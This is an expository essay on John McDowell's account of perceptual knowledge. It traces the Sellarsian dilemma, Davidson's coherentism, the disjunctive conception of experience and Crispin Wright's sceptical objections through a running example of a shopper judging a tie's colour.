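# McDowell on perceptual experience and indefeasible non-inferential knowledge

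## Justification without inference: the problem McDowell inherited

John McDowell, a South African-born philosopher who taught at Oxford and then at the University of Pittsburgh, has defended an unusually strong view of perception. He holds that when someone sees how things are, a feature of the world is itself present to them, and its presence gives them a ground for belief that they could not have if the belief were false. He adds that experience can supply such a ground only because it already draws on a rational person's concepts. Other philosophers contest both claims. McDowell makes them in response to the problem of how merely looking at a thing can entitle anyone to a belief about it, which he inherited mainly from the American philosophers Wilfrid Sellars and Donald Davidson.

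### A tie in a shop

In *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind*, a set of lectures from 1956, Sellars describes a young necktie salesman who has only ever looked at ties in daylight. After electric lamps arrive, he holds up a tie and calls it green, but a neighbour takes him outside, where the tie is plainly blue. The salesman protests that they saw that it was green inside, and the neighbour replies that "you can't see what isn't so".

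In the simpler version used from here on, a shopper looks at a tie and says that it is green. In the good case, the tie is green, the light shows its true color, and she sees that it is green. In the bad case, the tie is blue, the lamps make it look green, and she could not tell this experience from the one in the good case.

In the good case the shopper knows the tie's colour without having worked it out. Sellars's salesman, once he has learned about the lamps, can say in the shop that the tie is blue, but he infers this from the fact that it looks green and that blue things look green in this light. The shopper's knowledge is non-inferential, which means that its warrant does not consist in her having derived the belief from other beliefs. A warrant is whatever entitles a person to a belief; McDowell uses "justify", "entitle" and "warrant" interchangeably. Sellars presumed that no critic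 of "the given" had ever meant to deny the difference between inferring that something is so and seeing that it is; the dispute is over what the seeing contributes.

If a friend then mentions that the shop's lamps make blue ties look green, the remark is a defeater, which is further information that removes or weakens the shopper's warrant. It may do this even if the friend is wrong about the lamps and the tie really is green.

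An indefeasible warrant is one that a person cannot have while the belief it supports is false. If the shopper is entitled to her belief only because the tie looks green to her, her warrant is not indefeasible, since she could have the same warrant in front of a blue tie. She could not have it there if her warrant is that she sees that the tie is green, because seeing that something is so is factive, meaning that nobody can see that it is so unless it is. The word "indefeasible" can be confusing, because philosophers disagree about whether the shopper would still have such a warrant after the friend mentions the lamps.

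The shopper's ability to tell colours by looking is fallible, since its exercise sometimes fails, as it does under the lamps. This can seem to show that even in daylight it gives her only the sort of warrant that is compatible with error. Sellars described where this line of thought leads. Because no mark open to inspection distinguishes genuine seeings from misleading experiences, philosophers conclude that knowledge cannot rest on seeings, and they retreat to something safer, such as sensations of colour. Sellars thought that scarcely anyone would accept this reasoning if it were stated so baldly. People would instead argue that since knowledge does rest on seeings, it rests on members of a class that also includes failures. That reply leaves open how good a warrant the successes provide.

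Internalists hold that what warrants a belief must be available to the believer on reflection. *Internalist Foundationalism and the Sellarsian Dilemma* (2013) defines one version, access internalism, as the view that the believer must be aware of, or have access to, some reason to think her belief true or probable. Externalists deny this. For them, it may be enough that the shopper's eyes are reliable in this light, even if she has never thought about whether they are. Indefeasible warrant is easier to reconcile with externalism, because in the bad case the shopper could not discover by reflection that anything had gone wrong. McDowell nevertheless wants her warrant in the good case to be both indefeasible and available to her.

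### Why warrant cannot all come from other beliefs

The thought that some knowledge must rest on something other than argument goes back at least to Aristotle. BonJour (1978) called the usual case for it the epistemic regress argument. It relies on a modest principle about inference, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Foundationalist Theories of Epistemic Justification* illustrates with a man who predicts that Fred will soon die because Fred has cancer. If the man has only a hunch that Fred has cancer, his prediction has no warrant either. Inference passes warrant along, but there has to be some to pass. The argument then runs:

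1. Suppose that every warrant comes by inference from other beliefs.
2. Then a person has a warrant for one belief only if she has a warrant for a second, from which she can infer it, and for the second only if she has a warrant for a third, and so on.
3. The chain cannot loop back to where it began, because a belief cannot lend itself support that it does not already have.
4. It cannot go on for ever, because finite creatures cannot complete an endless course of reasoning.
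5. So if every warrant came by inference, nobody would have a warrant for any belief.

Strictly, this leaves a choice between scepticism and beliefs that get their warrant from somewhere else. Foundationalists hold that we do have warranted beliefs, so they choose the second. Coherentists reject the picture of a chain. They think beliefs support one another as parts of a web, and a belief is warranted by belonging to a coherent one. A few philosophers, including Peter Klein, accept the endless series and deny that it is a problem. They argue that people already have infinitely many warranted beliefs, such as that two is greater than one, that three is greater than one, and so on.

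Some foundationalists make the principle stricter by requiring both a warrant for the premise and a warrant for thinking that the premise makes the conclusion probable. If the shopper reasoned from the tie's looking green to its being green, she would then need a warrant for believing that things that look green in this light mostly are green, and another for thinking that her evidence supports that generalization. Each added warrant leads to a further regress. Other foundationalists reply, with some force, that defenders of the stricter principle confuse having a warrant with being able to show that one has it. But the original principle is enough to produce a regress.

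Foundationalism seems like common sense in the case of the tie, because the chain of justification stops when the shopper looks. But if her experience stops the chain, it has to support her belief without needing any support itself, and it is not obvious that anything can do both.

### The Sellarsian dilemma and the Myth of the Given

The shopper's visual experience, considered apart from her belief, might be a bare sensation, just an expanse of colour in her visual field. Or it might present the tie as green, and so already involve something like the classification she expresses when she speaks. Drawing on Sellars, BonJour built a dilemma from these possibilities, which philosophers now call the Sellarsian dilemma. A bare sensation needs no support because nothing in it could be correct or incorrect, but for the same reason it seems unable to count in favour of the tie's being green rather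 than blue. An experience that classes the tie as green is the right sort of thing to support the belief, but the classification can be mistaken, so it seems to need support of its own, and the regress starts again.

Sellars reached this difficulty through sense-datum theories, on which the immediate object of awareness is a private item such as a patch of colour. He observed that what a person knows is always a fact, that something is thus-and-so, whereas a patch of colour is a particular thing. Saying that we sense particulars therefore does not yet describe any knowledge. Classical sense-datum theorists wanted to hold that sensing a red item brings with it the non-inferential knowledge that the item is red. They also thought that a newborn can sense without being taught. But most of them, as empiricists, thought that people have to learn to recognise that things are red, since recognition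 means bringing things under general concepts. Any two of these claims rule out the third. If sensing brings no knowledge with it, it may still be a precondition of knowledge, but it cannot be the knowledge on which other knowledge rests. If sensing has to be learned, it has little in common with itches and afterimages, which were supposed to be its everyday examples. Theorists who instead say that knowledge of facts takes no learning give up a central empiricist conviction.

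Sellars concluded that the idea of a sense datum was a mongrel of two others. The first, a respectable one, is that there are inner episodes, such as sensations of red, without which nobody could see that a tie is red. The second is that some inner episodes are themselves knowledge and provide the evidence for everything else we believe about the world. Combining the two ideas makes simply having a sensation seem like the best kind of knowledge there is.

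The Myth of the Given is Sellars's name for the wider pattern. In one form it is the idea that there must be a layer of particular facts which we know without inference and without presupposing any other knowledge, and which serve as the final court of appeal for all claims about the world. This idea depends on there being self-authenticating episodes of awareness whose authority passes to the statements people make. The Myth can survive without sense data. Someone might propose that what is given is only the fact that the tie looks green to the shopper, which seems safer to report. Sellars uses the shop example to reply that a person can recognise that a tie looks green only if she has the concept of being green, and having that concept requires knowing something about the conditions in which one can tell a thing's colour by looking. The report that the tie looks green is therefore more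 cautious than the report that it is green, but no more basic.

Sellars makes two separate charges. One is about independence. Traditional empiricists thought observational knowledge depended on no other empirical knowledge. Sellars denied this, and even required observers to know that their own reports are reliable. McDowell gives priority to the other charge, which is about concepts. For McDowell, the Myth is the idea that sensing alone could justify a belief, without the conceptual capacities a rational person exercises in judging.

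Sellars explains why sensing alone falls short of knowledge with an image that McDowell made central to his own work. To call a state knowledge, Sellars wrote, is not to describe it empirically but to place it in "the logical space of reasons", where people justify their claims or at least could if asked. A thermometer responds reliably to temperature, and a person could be trained to say "green" just as reliably in front of green things, but the training alone would not make the utterance something the person has reason to say. In *Sellars and the Space of Reasons* (2018), McDowell connects this image with an earlier remark in the lectures, where Sellars calls it a radical mistake to think that facts about knowledge can be analysed without remainder into facts of other kinds. Sellars likened this to the mistake some philosophers find in attempts to define goodness in natural terms.

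Sellars did not conclude from this that empirical knowledge has no foundation. He allowed that observation reports support other beliefs in a way that those beliefs do not support them, although the reports depend on those beliefs in another respect. McDowell therefore reads him as clearing the way for a non-traditional empiricism, in which experience still does more than cause beliefs.

Foundationalists have an answer to the dilemma. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Richard Fumerton holds that a person can be directly aware of a fact, of her thought about it, and of the match between the two. These acts of awareness are not judgements, so they need no warrant, and together they make her aware of everything that makes the thought true. In the simplest version of such a view, the warrant is also indefeasible, since nobody can be directly aware of a pain that is not there.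 But people can know very little in this way. The standard examples are pains and colour experiences, and getting from those to a tie on a counter takes a great deal of further argument, which sceptics question. McDowell wants an equally good warrant for a belief about the tie.

The dilemma also has a gap, which Sellars's own treatment of "looks" exposes. According to Sellars, when the shopper says she sees that the tie is green, she credits her experience with the claim that it is green and endorses that claim. When she says only that it looks green, she credits her experience with the same claim but withholds the endorsement. ("Claim" is a metaphor that he promised to explain later.) So an experience can have the content that the tie is green without the person accepting that it is. The dilemma's demand for further support is compelling mainly when the person accepts the content. A shopper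 can be unreasonable in believing that the tie is green, but it is hard to see how she could be unreasonable in having it look green to her. This only leaves open the possibility that experience supports belief without needing support itself. A sentence in a novel also has content that nobody need accept, and it supports nothing. Anyone who holds that experience has content without being belief must explain why experience can provide support when such a sentence cannot, and Davidson later pressed a version of that challenge against McDowell.

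### Davidson: only beliefs justify beliefs

Davidson had concluded that experience could not justify anything. In *A Coherence Theory of Truth and Knowledge* (1983), he maintains that "nothing can count as a reason for holding a belief except another belief". He reaches this view by examining the ways sensations might be thought to justify beliefs.

One proposal is that sensations justify beliefs so modest that they contain no more than the sensation does. Davidson doubts that there are any such beliefs, and they would be too meagre to support any conclusion about the outside world. Another is that sensations justify people's beliefs about their own sensations, on the ground that nobody can be wrong about those. But if merely having the belief guarantees that it is true, the sensation is not what justifies it. The bolder proposal is that the sensation justifies a belief about the world. Davidson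 takes the case of a man who has the sensation of seeing a green light flash. An onlooker who knew of the sensation could infer that a green light was probably flashing. The man cannot make this inference, because he is supposed to be justified without relying on any belief that he has the sensation. Davidson also asks whether the sensation would still justify him if he believed he did not have it.

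Davidson argues that sensations stand in no logical relation to beliefs because they are not propositional attitudes. These are attitudes, such as belief, hope and fear, to something that could be true or false. Sensations are related to beliefs only as causes, and saying what caused a belief does not explain why anyone is justified in holding it. If we treat sensations as intermediaries between our beliefs and the world, then either they are mere causes and justify nothing, or they deliver information and, as Davidson puts it, may be lying. He concludes that we should allow causal intermediaries but no epistemic ones.

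Howard-Snyder, in *On an ‘Unintelligible’ Idea*, finds none of this compelling. No foundationalist ever held that causing a belief is enough to justify it. They all add a further condition, for instance that the experience makes the belief likely to be true, or that a person could not have the experience if the belief were false. An experience also doesn't need content to make a belief likely to be true. A pain is neither true nor false, yet feeling pain makes it overwhelmingly likely that one's belief that one is in pain is true.

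The example works against the claim that only something with content can raise the probability of a belief, but it less clearly answers the worry about the green light. A thermometer reading raises the probability of a belief about the temperature even if nobody looks at it, whereas Davidson wanted to know what the man himself had to go on. Howard-Snyder would say, correctly, that a person can be justified without being able to show it, but having something to go on requires less than being able to defend the belief. This is largely the dispute between internalists and externalists, and Davidson's argument will not persuade a convinced externalist. McDowell shares Davidson's demand and instead rejects the premise that experience lacks the relevant kind of content. In Howard-Snyder's summary, McDowell holds that a person takes in facts in experience and affirms them in belief.

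Davidson came close to considering this. In a companion essay, *Empirical Content*, he grants that perceiving that there is a black raven can certainly serve as evidence. He thinks this merely relocates the problem, because he takes perceiving that there is a raven to consist in a raven's causing one, in the right way, to believe that there is. On that analysis, seeing that the tie in the shop is green is having a belief with a suitable cause, and we still need to explain what warrants the belief. Davidson's objection depends on that analysis. Sellars allows that someone who at first vouches only for a tie's looking green may later, once her reasons for doubt are gone, say that she had seen it to be green all along. If such a person can have seen the tie's colour before she believed anything about it, then Davidson has overlooked a possible source of warrant for her belief.

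If Davidson is right, however, it is hard to say what connects a body of beliefs to the world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* points out that a theory that gives experience no essential role offers little reason to expect coherent beliefs to reflect the world accurately, and that any coherent system is contradicted by other conceivable systems that are just as coherent. Davidson replied that belief is by its nature mostly true. To find out what a stranger's sentences mean, an interpreter has to start from what prompts the stranger to assent to them. If green things regularly prompt assent to a certain sentence, the interpreter takes the sentence to be about green things. On this view, causes help to fix what beliefs are about, so nobody can be wrong about most things, and each belief that fits with the rest has a presumption in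 its favour. In an afterword of 1987 Davidson regretted having called this a coherence theory, but he did not withdraw the claim that only a person's other beliefs can justify a belief.

This is an ingenious reply to someone who suspects that all our beliefs might be false together, but it is much less helpful in explaining how the shopper's belief is justified. Before she looked at the tie, nothing she believed favoured green over blue. On Davidson's account, the tie caused her belief about its colour, but any justification the belief has comes from its fit with everything else she thinks. Most people would give the look of the tie as her reason, yet on this account it is no part of her reason. Michael Ayers calls Davidson's two leading claims, that it is absurd to speak of confronting beliefs with reality and that only coherence can justify them, "two dogmas of idealism". McDowell pictures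 the danger as a system of beliefs spinning frictionless in the void, an image The Philosophers' Magazine borrows in discussing coherence theories generally.

McDowell agrees with Sellars that bare sensing cannot justify a belief, and with Davidson that a reason must have the kind of content a belief has. But he also wants the look of the tie to be the shopper's reason for believing that it is green, so he must explain how an experience, which is not a belief, can be a reason. He must also explain how good a reason it can be. In daylight the shopper relies on the same eyesight that can mislead her about color under the lamps. McDowell has to say whether it gives her only a ground that she would also have had in front of a blue tie, or one that she could not have unless the tie were green.

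## The 1982 argument that seeing can put the fact itself in reach, and the sceptic's answer

McDowell answers that in daylight the shopper has a ground for her belief that nobody looking at a blue tie could have. He first argued for this in *Criteria, Defeasibility, and Knowledge* (1982), which starts from the different problem of how we know that other people are in pain.

Many readers of Ludwig Wittgenstein thought that he had dealt with that problem through the notion of a criterion. In *Second Thoughts about Criteria*, Crispin Wright (1984) lists the features they attributed to criteria. Someone who recognises that the criteria for a claim hold can thereby have sceptic-proof knowledge that the claim is true. The criteria are necessarily good evidence for the claim, and so fix what it means. A claim typically has several criteria, and whether they hold is a public matter. Criteria are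 also defeasible, so someone who knows that they hold may still learn something that defeats the support they give the claim.

Suppose a footballer is writhing on the grass and clutching his shin. If his behaviour entailed that he was in pain, nobody could fake an injury this way. If it were only correlated with pain, a spectator would first have to establish the correlation, and she could check it only in her own case. The criterial reading seems to avoid both difficulties. It holds that anyone who understands the word "pain" already counts writhing as good evidence of pain, but it allows that someone who writhes may be faking.

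McDowell thinks that this combination cannot deliver knowledge. Two spectators at different matches might each watch a player writhe, with no reason for suspicion, when the first spectator's player is hurt and the second's is acting. On the criterial reading, the spectators have the same ground, since the criteria hold at both matches, yet only the first is supposed to know that her player is in pain. The difference between them is that her player really is in pain, but on this reading neither spectator's experience reaches that fact. McDowell asks how a fact beyond what either has to go on could give one of them knowledge and leave the other ignorant. He concludes that if the reading were right, neither would know, because for all the first spectator could tell, her player might be acting too.

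Lottery cases lend this some support. Someone who holds one ticket in a million has overwhelming reason to think it will lose, but most people would deny that she knows this before the draw, even if the ticket does lose. Adding truth to her excellent evidence does not produce knowledge. However, fallibilists, who think that people can know things on grounds that leave room for error, seldom claim that truth is all they need to add. They might say that the first spectator knows because the player's pain is what makes him writhe, or because players in her league hardly ever act. McDowell has to reply that these facts are not available to her either. His objection is therefore strongest for someone who already thinks that whatever separates knowledge from ignorance must be available to the knower. A thoroughgoing externalist can dismiss it, but Wright could not, and he came to doubt whether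 the notion of a criterion, as its advocates ordinarily interpreted it, was even coherent.

McDowell also suggests another way to read Wittgenstein, on which the criteria for being in pain only seem to be met at the second match. The first spectator sees a man expressing his pain. That expression is distinct from the pain but could not occur without it, and an actor can only imitate it. On this reading, the spectators never had the same grounds for judging that a player was in pain.

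### The argument from illusion

It seems obvious to many people that the spectators must have the same ground, and McDowell traces this conviction to an old argument about perception, the argument from illusion. Applied to the shopper, it runs as follows:

1. In the bad case, the shopper's experience gives her only a mere appearance that the tie is green, which is compatible with its being blue.
2. She could not tell the bad case from the good case.
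3. So her experience gives her the same thing in the good case as in the bad case. **(McDowell rejects this step.)**
4. So in the good case, too, it gives her only something that is compatible with the tie's being blue.
5. So whatever warrant her experience provides in the good case, it is no better than the warrant it provides in the bad case.

McDowell calls the resulting picture the highest common factor view, after the term in arithmetic. On this view, experience contributes to a warrant only what the good and bad cases share, so it contributes no more in the good case than in the bad one.

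McDowell accepts the first two steps but denies that the third follows from them. The second step is about whether the shopper can tell two situations apart, while the third is about what each situation makes available to her. Two things can differ greatly even if she can't tell which one is in front of her. Wright (2008), in *Comment on John McDowell*, gives the example that one may mistake a waxwork for a living person, but it does not follow that living people have a waxwork component.

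McDowell replaces the third step with the disjunctive conception of appearances. When it appears to the shopper that the tie is green, either this is a mere appearance (the bad case) or the fact that the tie is green is making itself manifest to her (the good case). In the good case, her experience is the tie's colour being in view, rather than a mere appearance with something added, such as a suitable cause. Wright credits the original idea to J. M. Hinton, and Paul Snowdon also developed it, but McDowell uses it mainly in the theory of knowledge.

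McDowell returned to the third step in *The Disjunctive Conception of Experience as Material for a Transcendental Argument*, published in English in 2006 and reprinted in 2008. The Portuguese version, *A concepção disjuntiva da experiência como material para um argumento transcendental* (McDowell 2005), distinguishes two ways of taking the claim that the shopper could not tell the cases apart. The claim might be meant as an account of what misleading experiences are like, which would explain why people fall for them. J. L. Austin, the Oxford philosopher of ordinary language, had disputed such accounts, and McDowell regards them as open to argument. He thinks the claim is better taken as simply recording what such an account would explain, namely that our capacity to find things out by perceiving is fallible. Nobody denies that it is fallible, but the fact that the shopper sometimes gets colours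 wrong does not show how good her position is when she gets one right.

McDowell adds that the disjunctive conception allows the two cases to have a great deal in common. In both, for example, the tie looks green to the shopper. The only difference the conception requires is in their epistemic significance, that is, in how much warrant they can give a belief. If a psychologist found the same processes at work in her visual system on both occasions, McDowell could accept the finding.

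### Not a further piece of evidence

McDowell's view would fail if it required the shopper to check whether her experience is one in which the fact is manifest before she says that the tie is green. A shopper under the lamps could carry out the same check and get the same result, which is what it means to say that she cannot tell the cases apart.

For McDowell, seeing the tie's colour puts the shopper in a position to know it, and she doesn't have to establish that she is in that position before she can make use of it. When he says that experience discloses a fact to someone, he is mainly denying that what her experience makes available falls short of the fact, as it would if she could have it when the fact did not obtain. The shopper also doesn't infer that the tie is green from the premises that she sees that it is green and that nobody can see what isn't so. That argument is valid, but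 she could not be warranted in its first premise without already being in a position to know its conclusion.

McDowell separates two demands that philosophers often treat as one. He accepts that a person's warrant must not depend on matters wholly outside her awareness. In his terms, nothing "blankly external" to how things are with her subjectively can contribute to it. But he rejects the demand that she be able to show she has the warrant, starting from premises a doubter would grant. He argues that in the good case, the fact that the tie is green contributes to the shopper's warrant without being blankly external to her subjective situation, because that situation includes her seeing that the tie is green.

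The result is an unusual internalism. Archer, in *McDowell's Account of Perceptual Knowledge*, formulates it as the principle that if two people are subjectively identical, whatever worlds they inhabit, they are identical in every respect relevant to the justification of their beliefs. Most internalists would accept this principle, add that the shopper in daylight and the shopper under the lamps are subjectively identical, and conclude that the two are equally justified. McDowell accepts the principle but denies that the shoppers are subjectively identical, because only the one in daylight has the tie's colour in view.

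Some readers feel that this is cheating, because "subjectively" no longer means what they thought it meant. The complaint is partly fair as a point about words, but internalists need more than that. They wanted justification to depend on what a person has access to, and it is a further claim that she has access only to what she could not be mistaken about. That claim is plausible if access means being able to sort one's situation correctly every time, but not for access in general, since a person can have access to a library that she sometimes fails to find. It is harder to say whether a thinker can have reflective access to which case she is in when she could not tell the cases apart. On this question Dennis (2014), in *Criteria for indefeasible knowledge*, suspects that McDowell's premises are inconsistent.

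### The retreat to appearances

In *Knowledge and the Internal* (1995), McDowell asks why anyone would find the highest common factor view attractive, given that it makes knowledge so hard to explain. He begins from Sellars's idea that to know something is to have a certain standing in the space of reasons. Philosophers are drawn to the view when they notice that a careful, rational person can still end up with a false belief. The shopper under the lamps has looked properly and has no reason for doubt, yet she is wrong. It then seems that reason alone can establish only how things appear to her, which she can get right whatever the external world is like. McDowell describes this as a withdrawal of the space of reasons from the external world into an inner region.

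After this retreat, philosophers respond in different ways. Sceptics hold that reasoning from appearances never yields knowledge of the world. Optimists about reason hope that it can supply principles for moving safely from appearances to facts. But no such principle guards against every unfavourable circumstance, because a shopper who follows the best possible policy for judging colours may still be misled by the lighting. Extreme externalists give up on the space of reasons and treat knowledge as the output of a reliable mechanism, a position McDowell largely sets aside.

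He spends most of the paper on a compromise, the hybrid view. Its defenders accept that the shopper's standing in the space of reasons is the same in both cases. How the tie looks entitles her to believe that it is green, and she knows that it is green if her belief is also true. Its truth is a further condition, external to her standing in the space of reasons. This resembles the traditional definition of knowledge as justified true belief, and it sounds like common sense to many philosophers, because however careful the shopper is, whether she is right also depends on the world.

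McDowell thinks the hybrid view repeats the mistake about the two spectators. If a shopper's rational powers cannot reach the fact that the tie is green, it is hard to see how that fact could make her a knower while another shopper with the same standing remains ignorant. The hybrid theorist can say only that the first shopper was lucky, in that her belief happens to be true and nothing in her position explains why.

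McDowell agrees that knowledge depends on what he calls favours from the world. The world has to be the way it appears, and the shopper can't guarantee that it is, however careful she is. But he denies that the favour must therefore be something additional to her standing in the space of reasons. When the light in the shop is good and the tie is as it looks, she sees that it is green, and seeing that it is green is her standing, even though she needed the world's help to attain it. Similarly, a man can open a door only if nobody has bolted it from the other side, which is not up to him. Even so, when the door opens, he has opened it, and nobody thinks his real accomplishment was only to try.

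The comparison makes McDowell's position easier to accept, but it does not refute the hybrid theorist, who can agree that "sees that the tie is green" describes an accomplishment and still ask which part of it provides the justification. Both shoppers have also been equally careful, and neither deserves criticism, which many internalists take as decisive evidence that they are equally justified. McDowell has to distinguish being blameless from being warranted, and say that the shopper under the lamps has made no mistake in reasoning but has a poorer ground than the one in daylight. People already make this distinction about other grounds. Someone who relies on a forged certificate may be blameless, yet she lacks the entitlement that a genuine certificate would have given her. Much of the disagreement between McDowell and his opponents is about whether people should make the same distinction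 about experience. Those opponents include Robert Brandom, who read the paper as a step towards a social account of knowledge that McDowell rejects.

Vega Encabo (2006), in *Appearances and Disjunctions*, finds a tension within McDowell's own view. Every standing in the space of reasons is supposed to require rational support. But on the disjunctive conception, a person can entertain the content of an experience without accepting it and before that content has any rational support, so it isn't clear how merely having the experience could amount to a standing. McDowell's best reply is that the standing comes from the fact's being manifest, and not from the content alone, which is also present in the bad case. The question is then again whether the shopper is entitled to take the fact to be manifest.

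### Wright's sceptic

Wright's objection to this step, in *(Anti-)Sceptics Simple and Subtle* (2002), starts from an argument by G. E. Moore, who held up his hands, said that here was a hand, and inferred that there is an external world. The inference is valid, and Moore was surely as certain of the premise as anyone can be of anything, yet almost everyone feels that he begged the question. Wright explains why by separating two properties that an argument can have. Warrant is closed under an entailment if whoever has a warrant for the premises also has one for the conclusion. Warrant transmits across an entailment if a person could acquire a warrant for the conclusion, perhaps for the first time, by getting one for the premises and seeing that the argument is valid. Warrant can be closed under an entailment without transmitting across it.

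Someone who lives near a film studio watches a player kick a ball into a net. She knows that the scene is as likely to be staged for the cameras as to be part of a real match. If a goal has been scored, it follows that a match is going on. But what she sees doesn't warrant believing that a goal has been scored until she learns, perhaps from a bystander, that the match is real. Once she knows this, she would be foolish to treat the goal as an additional reason for believing that there is a match.

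Wright's sceptic claims that all of us are in her position with respect to the material world. Sensory evidence is our only basis for beliefs about particular things, but it supports them only if we already have a warrant for believing that there is a material world which experience by and large reveals. We cannot get that warrant from our beliefs about particular things without circularity, and nothing else could supply it. Yet the belief in such a world needs a warrant, since it could be false. If so, everything we think about our surroundings rests on an assumption we have no grounds for.

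The natural place for McDowell to object is the start, where the sceptic treats experience as evidence from which we reach conclusions about the world. On his view the shopper doesn't move from an experience to the tie. Wright expected this, and rewrote the argument so that it uses the disjunctive conception:

1. Either I perceive a hand before me, or I am deluded in some way.
2. Here is a hand.
3. Therefore there is a material world.

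As long as perceptions and delusions can be subjectively indistinguishable, anyone who wants to be cautious can fall back on the first line. In ordinary life people pass straight from it to the second line. They treat the favourable half of the disjunction as justified merely because the disjunction is justified and they have no evidence for the unfavourable half. Wright calls this a fallacy unless they have some standing reason to discount delusions. The only plausible one is a prior entitlement to believe that delusions are rare, and believing that amounts to believing that there is a material world that we mostly perceive as it is. So the sceptic can accept everything McDowell says about what perceiving is. For Wright, whether perception reaches the world directly "is one issue", and whether claims based on it rest on a defeasible inference is another.

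In the paper of 2005 and 2006, McDowell replies that Wright has given the disjunction the role that the highest common factor used to play. The disjunction is what the good case and the bad case have in common, so it provides at best a defeasible basis for saying that here is a hand. McDowell agrees that the sceptic would win if our warrant for such claims had to depend on the disjunction, but the disjunctive conception was meant to deny that it does. In the good case, the shopper's warrant is that she sees that the tie is green, and anyone who has that warrant does not first need grounds for dismissing the bad case.

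McDowell also concedes that the disjunctive conception does not help Moore. Someone who has let the sceptic put the existence of the material world in doubt cannot then assume that she sees a hand, since whether anyone ever sees a hand is part of what is in doubt. An indefeasible warrant transmits no better in that setting than a defeasible one. McDowell aims to remove the thought, on which the sceptic relies, that experience could never, even at its best, reveal how things are. Without that thought, he says, sceptical scenarios such as Descartes's demon no longer dramatise a predicament that we already know ourselves to be in. We may then reverse the sceptic's order, in which we must rule out the demon before trusting our eyes, and say that we know there is no demon because we know a great deal about our surroundings, which we could not know if there were one.

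### What entitles her to say that she sees?

Wright can still ask a simpler version of his question after this reply. Even if seeing the tie's colour is an excellent warrant, what warrants the shopper in believing that she has that warrant?

McDowell replies that it is the fact that she sees the tie's colour. People who can perceive things and who understand themselves as perceivers can often use the same capacities to tell that they are perceiving them. He borrows a case that Wright had taken from the American philosopher Fred Dretske, in which a visitor to a zoo can recognise a zebra when she sees one. If the animal in the pen is a cleverly painted mule, she doesn't recognise it as a zebra, and she lacks the warrant she thinks she has. So her ability to identify zebras is fallible, and so is her ability to know when she is seeing one. But if the animal is a zebra in plain view, the same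 fallible ability enables her to see that it is a zebra and to know that she sees it. She need not retreat to the weaker claim that either she sees a zebra or something is misleading her.

In the 2008 comment, Wright calls this insufficient. He describes a man who knowingly takes part in a trial of a hallucinogenic drug. Half of the participants get the drug and half get a vitamin pill that looks and tastes the same, and nobody is told which. Those who get the drug will slip, within minutes and without noticing, into a coherent hallucination that lasts for hours. After the man swallows his pill, a nurse leads him to a recreation room with a swimming pool, a snooker table, and a cricket match on television. He got the vitamin, and is perceiving all of it perfectly well. Wright says, convincingly, that the man does not know that there is a swimming pool in front of him, and isn't even justified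 in claiming that there is. He has no evidence that his senses are malfunctioning, but he has to treat it as an open question whether they are, and that is enough to neutralise the evidence of his eyes.

McDowell can accept this verdict. He could say that the man perceives the pool but isn't in a position to see that there is a pool, or that the possible effects of the drug keep him from using an available warrant. Either way, McDowell must admit that directly perceiving something does not by itself put someone in a position to know about it, and Wright is right that some of McDowell's formulations suggest otherwise. Wright makes the same complaint with the well-known example of a driver who looks at the one real barn in a district full of barn façades.

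But to get from the drug trial to scepticism, Wright's sceptic has to show that everyone is in the man's position. The sceptic argues that the man has balanced evidence about whether he is perceiving, that having no evidence either way is a special case of balanced evidence, and that none of us has any evidence either way, since what an experience is like for us would be the same in a perfect counterfeit. The last premise is the doubtful one. It is true only if a person's evidence about her situation is limited to what she would also have in the counterfeit, and this is the highest common factor view again, now applied to the question of which case she is in. Wright denies that he relies on this view and says that the trouble arises only because the states are indistinguishable, as Descartes thought. But even if the shopper could not tell a bad case from a good one, it doesn't follow that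 she has no evidence in the good case. The man in the trial, unlike her, has a positive reason to think that there is an even chance that he is hallucinating.

Wright has a second argument, about dreaming, which doesn't rely on evidence that falls short of the facts. It has two premises, both about a person at a particular moment. The first is that she has no adequate warrant for believing that she isn't having a perfectly lucid, coherent dream. The second is that, because dreaming excludes perceiving, she has a warrant for this conditional: if she has a warrant for a claim that she could support only by perceiving something now, then she isn't dreaming. In Wright's notation, with W for "she has a warrant for", D for "she is dreaming" and P for the claim about her surroundings, the premises are ¬W(¬D) and W(WP → ¬D). Suppose she has a warrant for P, and that whoever has a warrant also has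 a warrant for believing that she has it, so that WP gives WWP. Since warrant carries over to what follows from warranted beliefs, W(¬D) follows, which contradicts the first premise. So she has no warrant for P. Without the assumption that warrants are themselves warranted, the argument still shows that she has no warrant for believing that she has a warrant for P, which most people would find nearly as bad.

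Wright's more subtle defence of the first premise is that evidence that one isn't dreaming would have to come from an empirical procedure, such as pinching oneself. He argues that the result of a procedure can be no better supported than one's independent evidence that one carried it out and did not dream it. McDowell would have to deny that this evidence must be independent. On his account, the shopper's knowledge that she is awake may rest on what she knows about the shop, and she doesn't need to secure it beforehand. This position is consistent but unlikely to satisfy anyone who finds the premise plausible. Wright wants a reason to think that the good case is common, or that it ever occurs, and McDowell will not offer one that is independent of perceptual knowledge.

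Philosophers still disagree about how much this matters. Pritchard, in *Wright contra McDowell on perceptual knowledge and scepticism*, maintains that McDowell's view is a viable alternative to Wright's, given further argument that McDowell may or may not accept. *Counterfeiting Perceptual Experience* sides with the critics, reconstructing the sceptical argument that worries McDowell and denying that the disjunctive conception has the merits he claims for it. The critics are right that McDowell has not shown the sceptic that we have perceptual knowledge. He agrees, and, following Barry Stroud, thinks it a mistake to try. But Wright's arguments do not refute McDowell's case that the shopper's fallibility doesn't by itself make her warrant second-rate.

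### The transcendental argument

So far McDowell has shown at most that the disjunctive conception is an option. The third step of the argument from illusion does not follow from the first two, but it might still be true. In the later paper he argues that we cannot do without the disjunctive conception, and calls his argument transcendental. His *Response to Stelios Virvidakis* (2006) explains that a transcendental argument purports to establish something by showing that, without it, something else the opponent will not dispute would be impossible.

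P. F. Strawson, the Oxford philosopher, had used arguments of this type, inspired by Kant, to reach conclusions about the world. Unless there were objects that exist when nobody perceives them, for instance, our experience could not be as it is. Stroud objected that reflection on our own thought and experience could show at most how we have to conceive of the world, and Strawson came to agree. McDowell's conclusion is of neither kind. It is about the positions that perceivers can occupy, and he reaches it like this:

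1. Experience at least purports to be of objective reality. When the shopper looks at the tie, it seems to her that something in front of her is a certain way.
2. Following Sellars on "looks", the idea of its looking to her as if the tie is green covers two sorts of case, those in which she sees that it is green and those in which it merely looks that way.
3. Experiences of the second sort are misleading because they present themselves as belonging to the first sort.
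4. So nobody can understand how experience purports to be of objective reality without making sense of experiences in which objective facts really are available to the perceiver.
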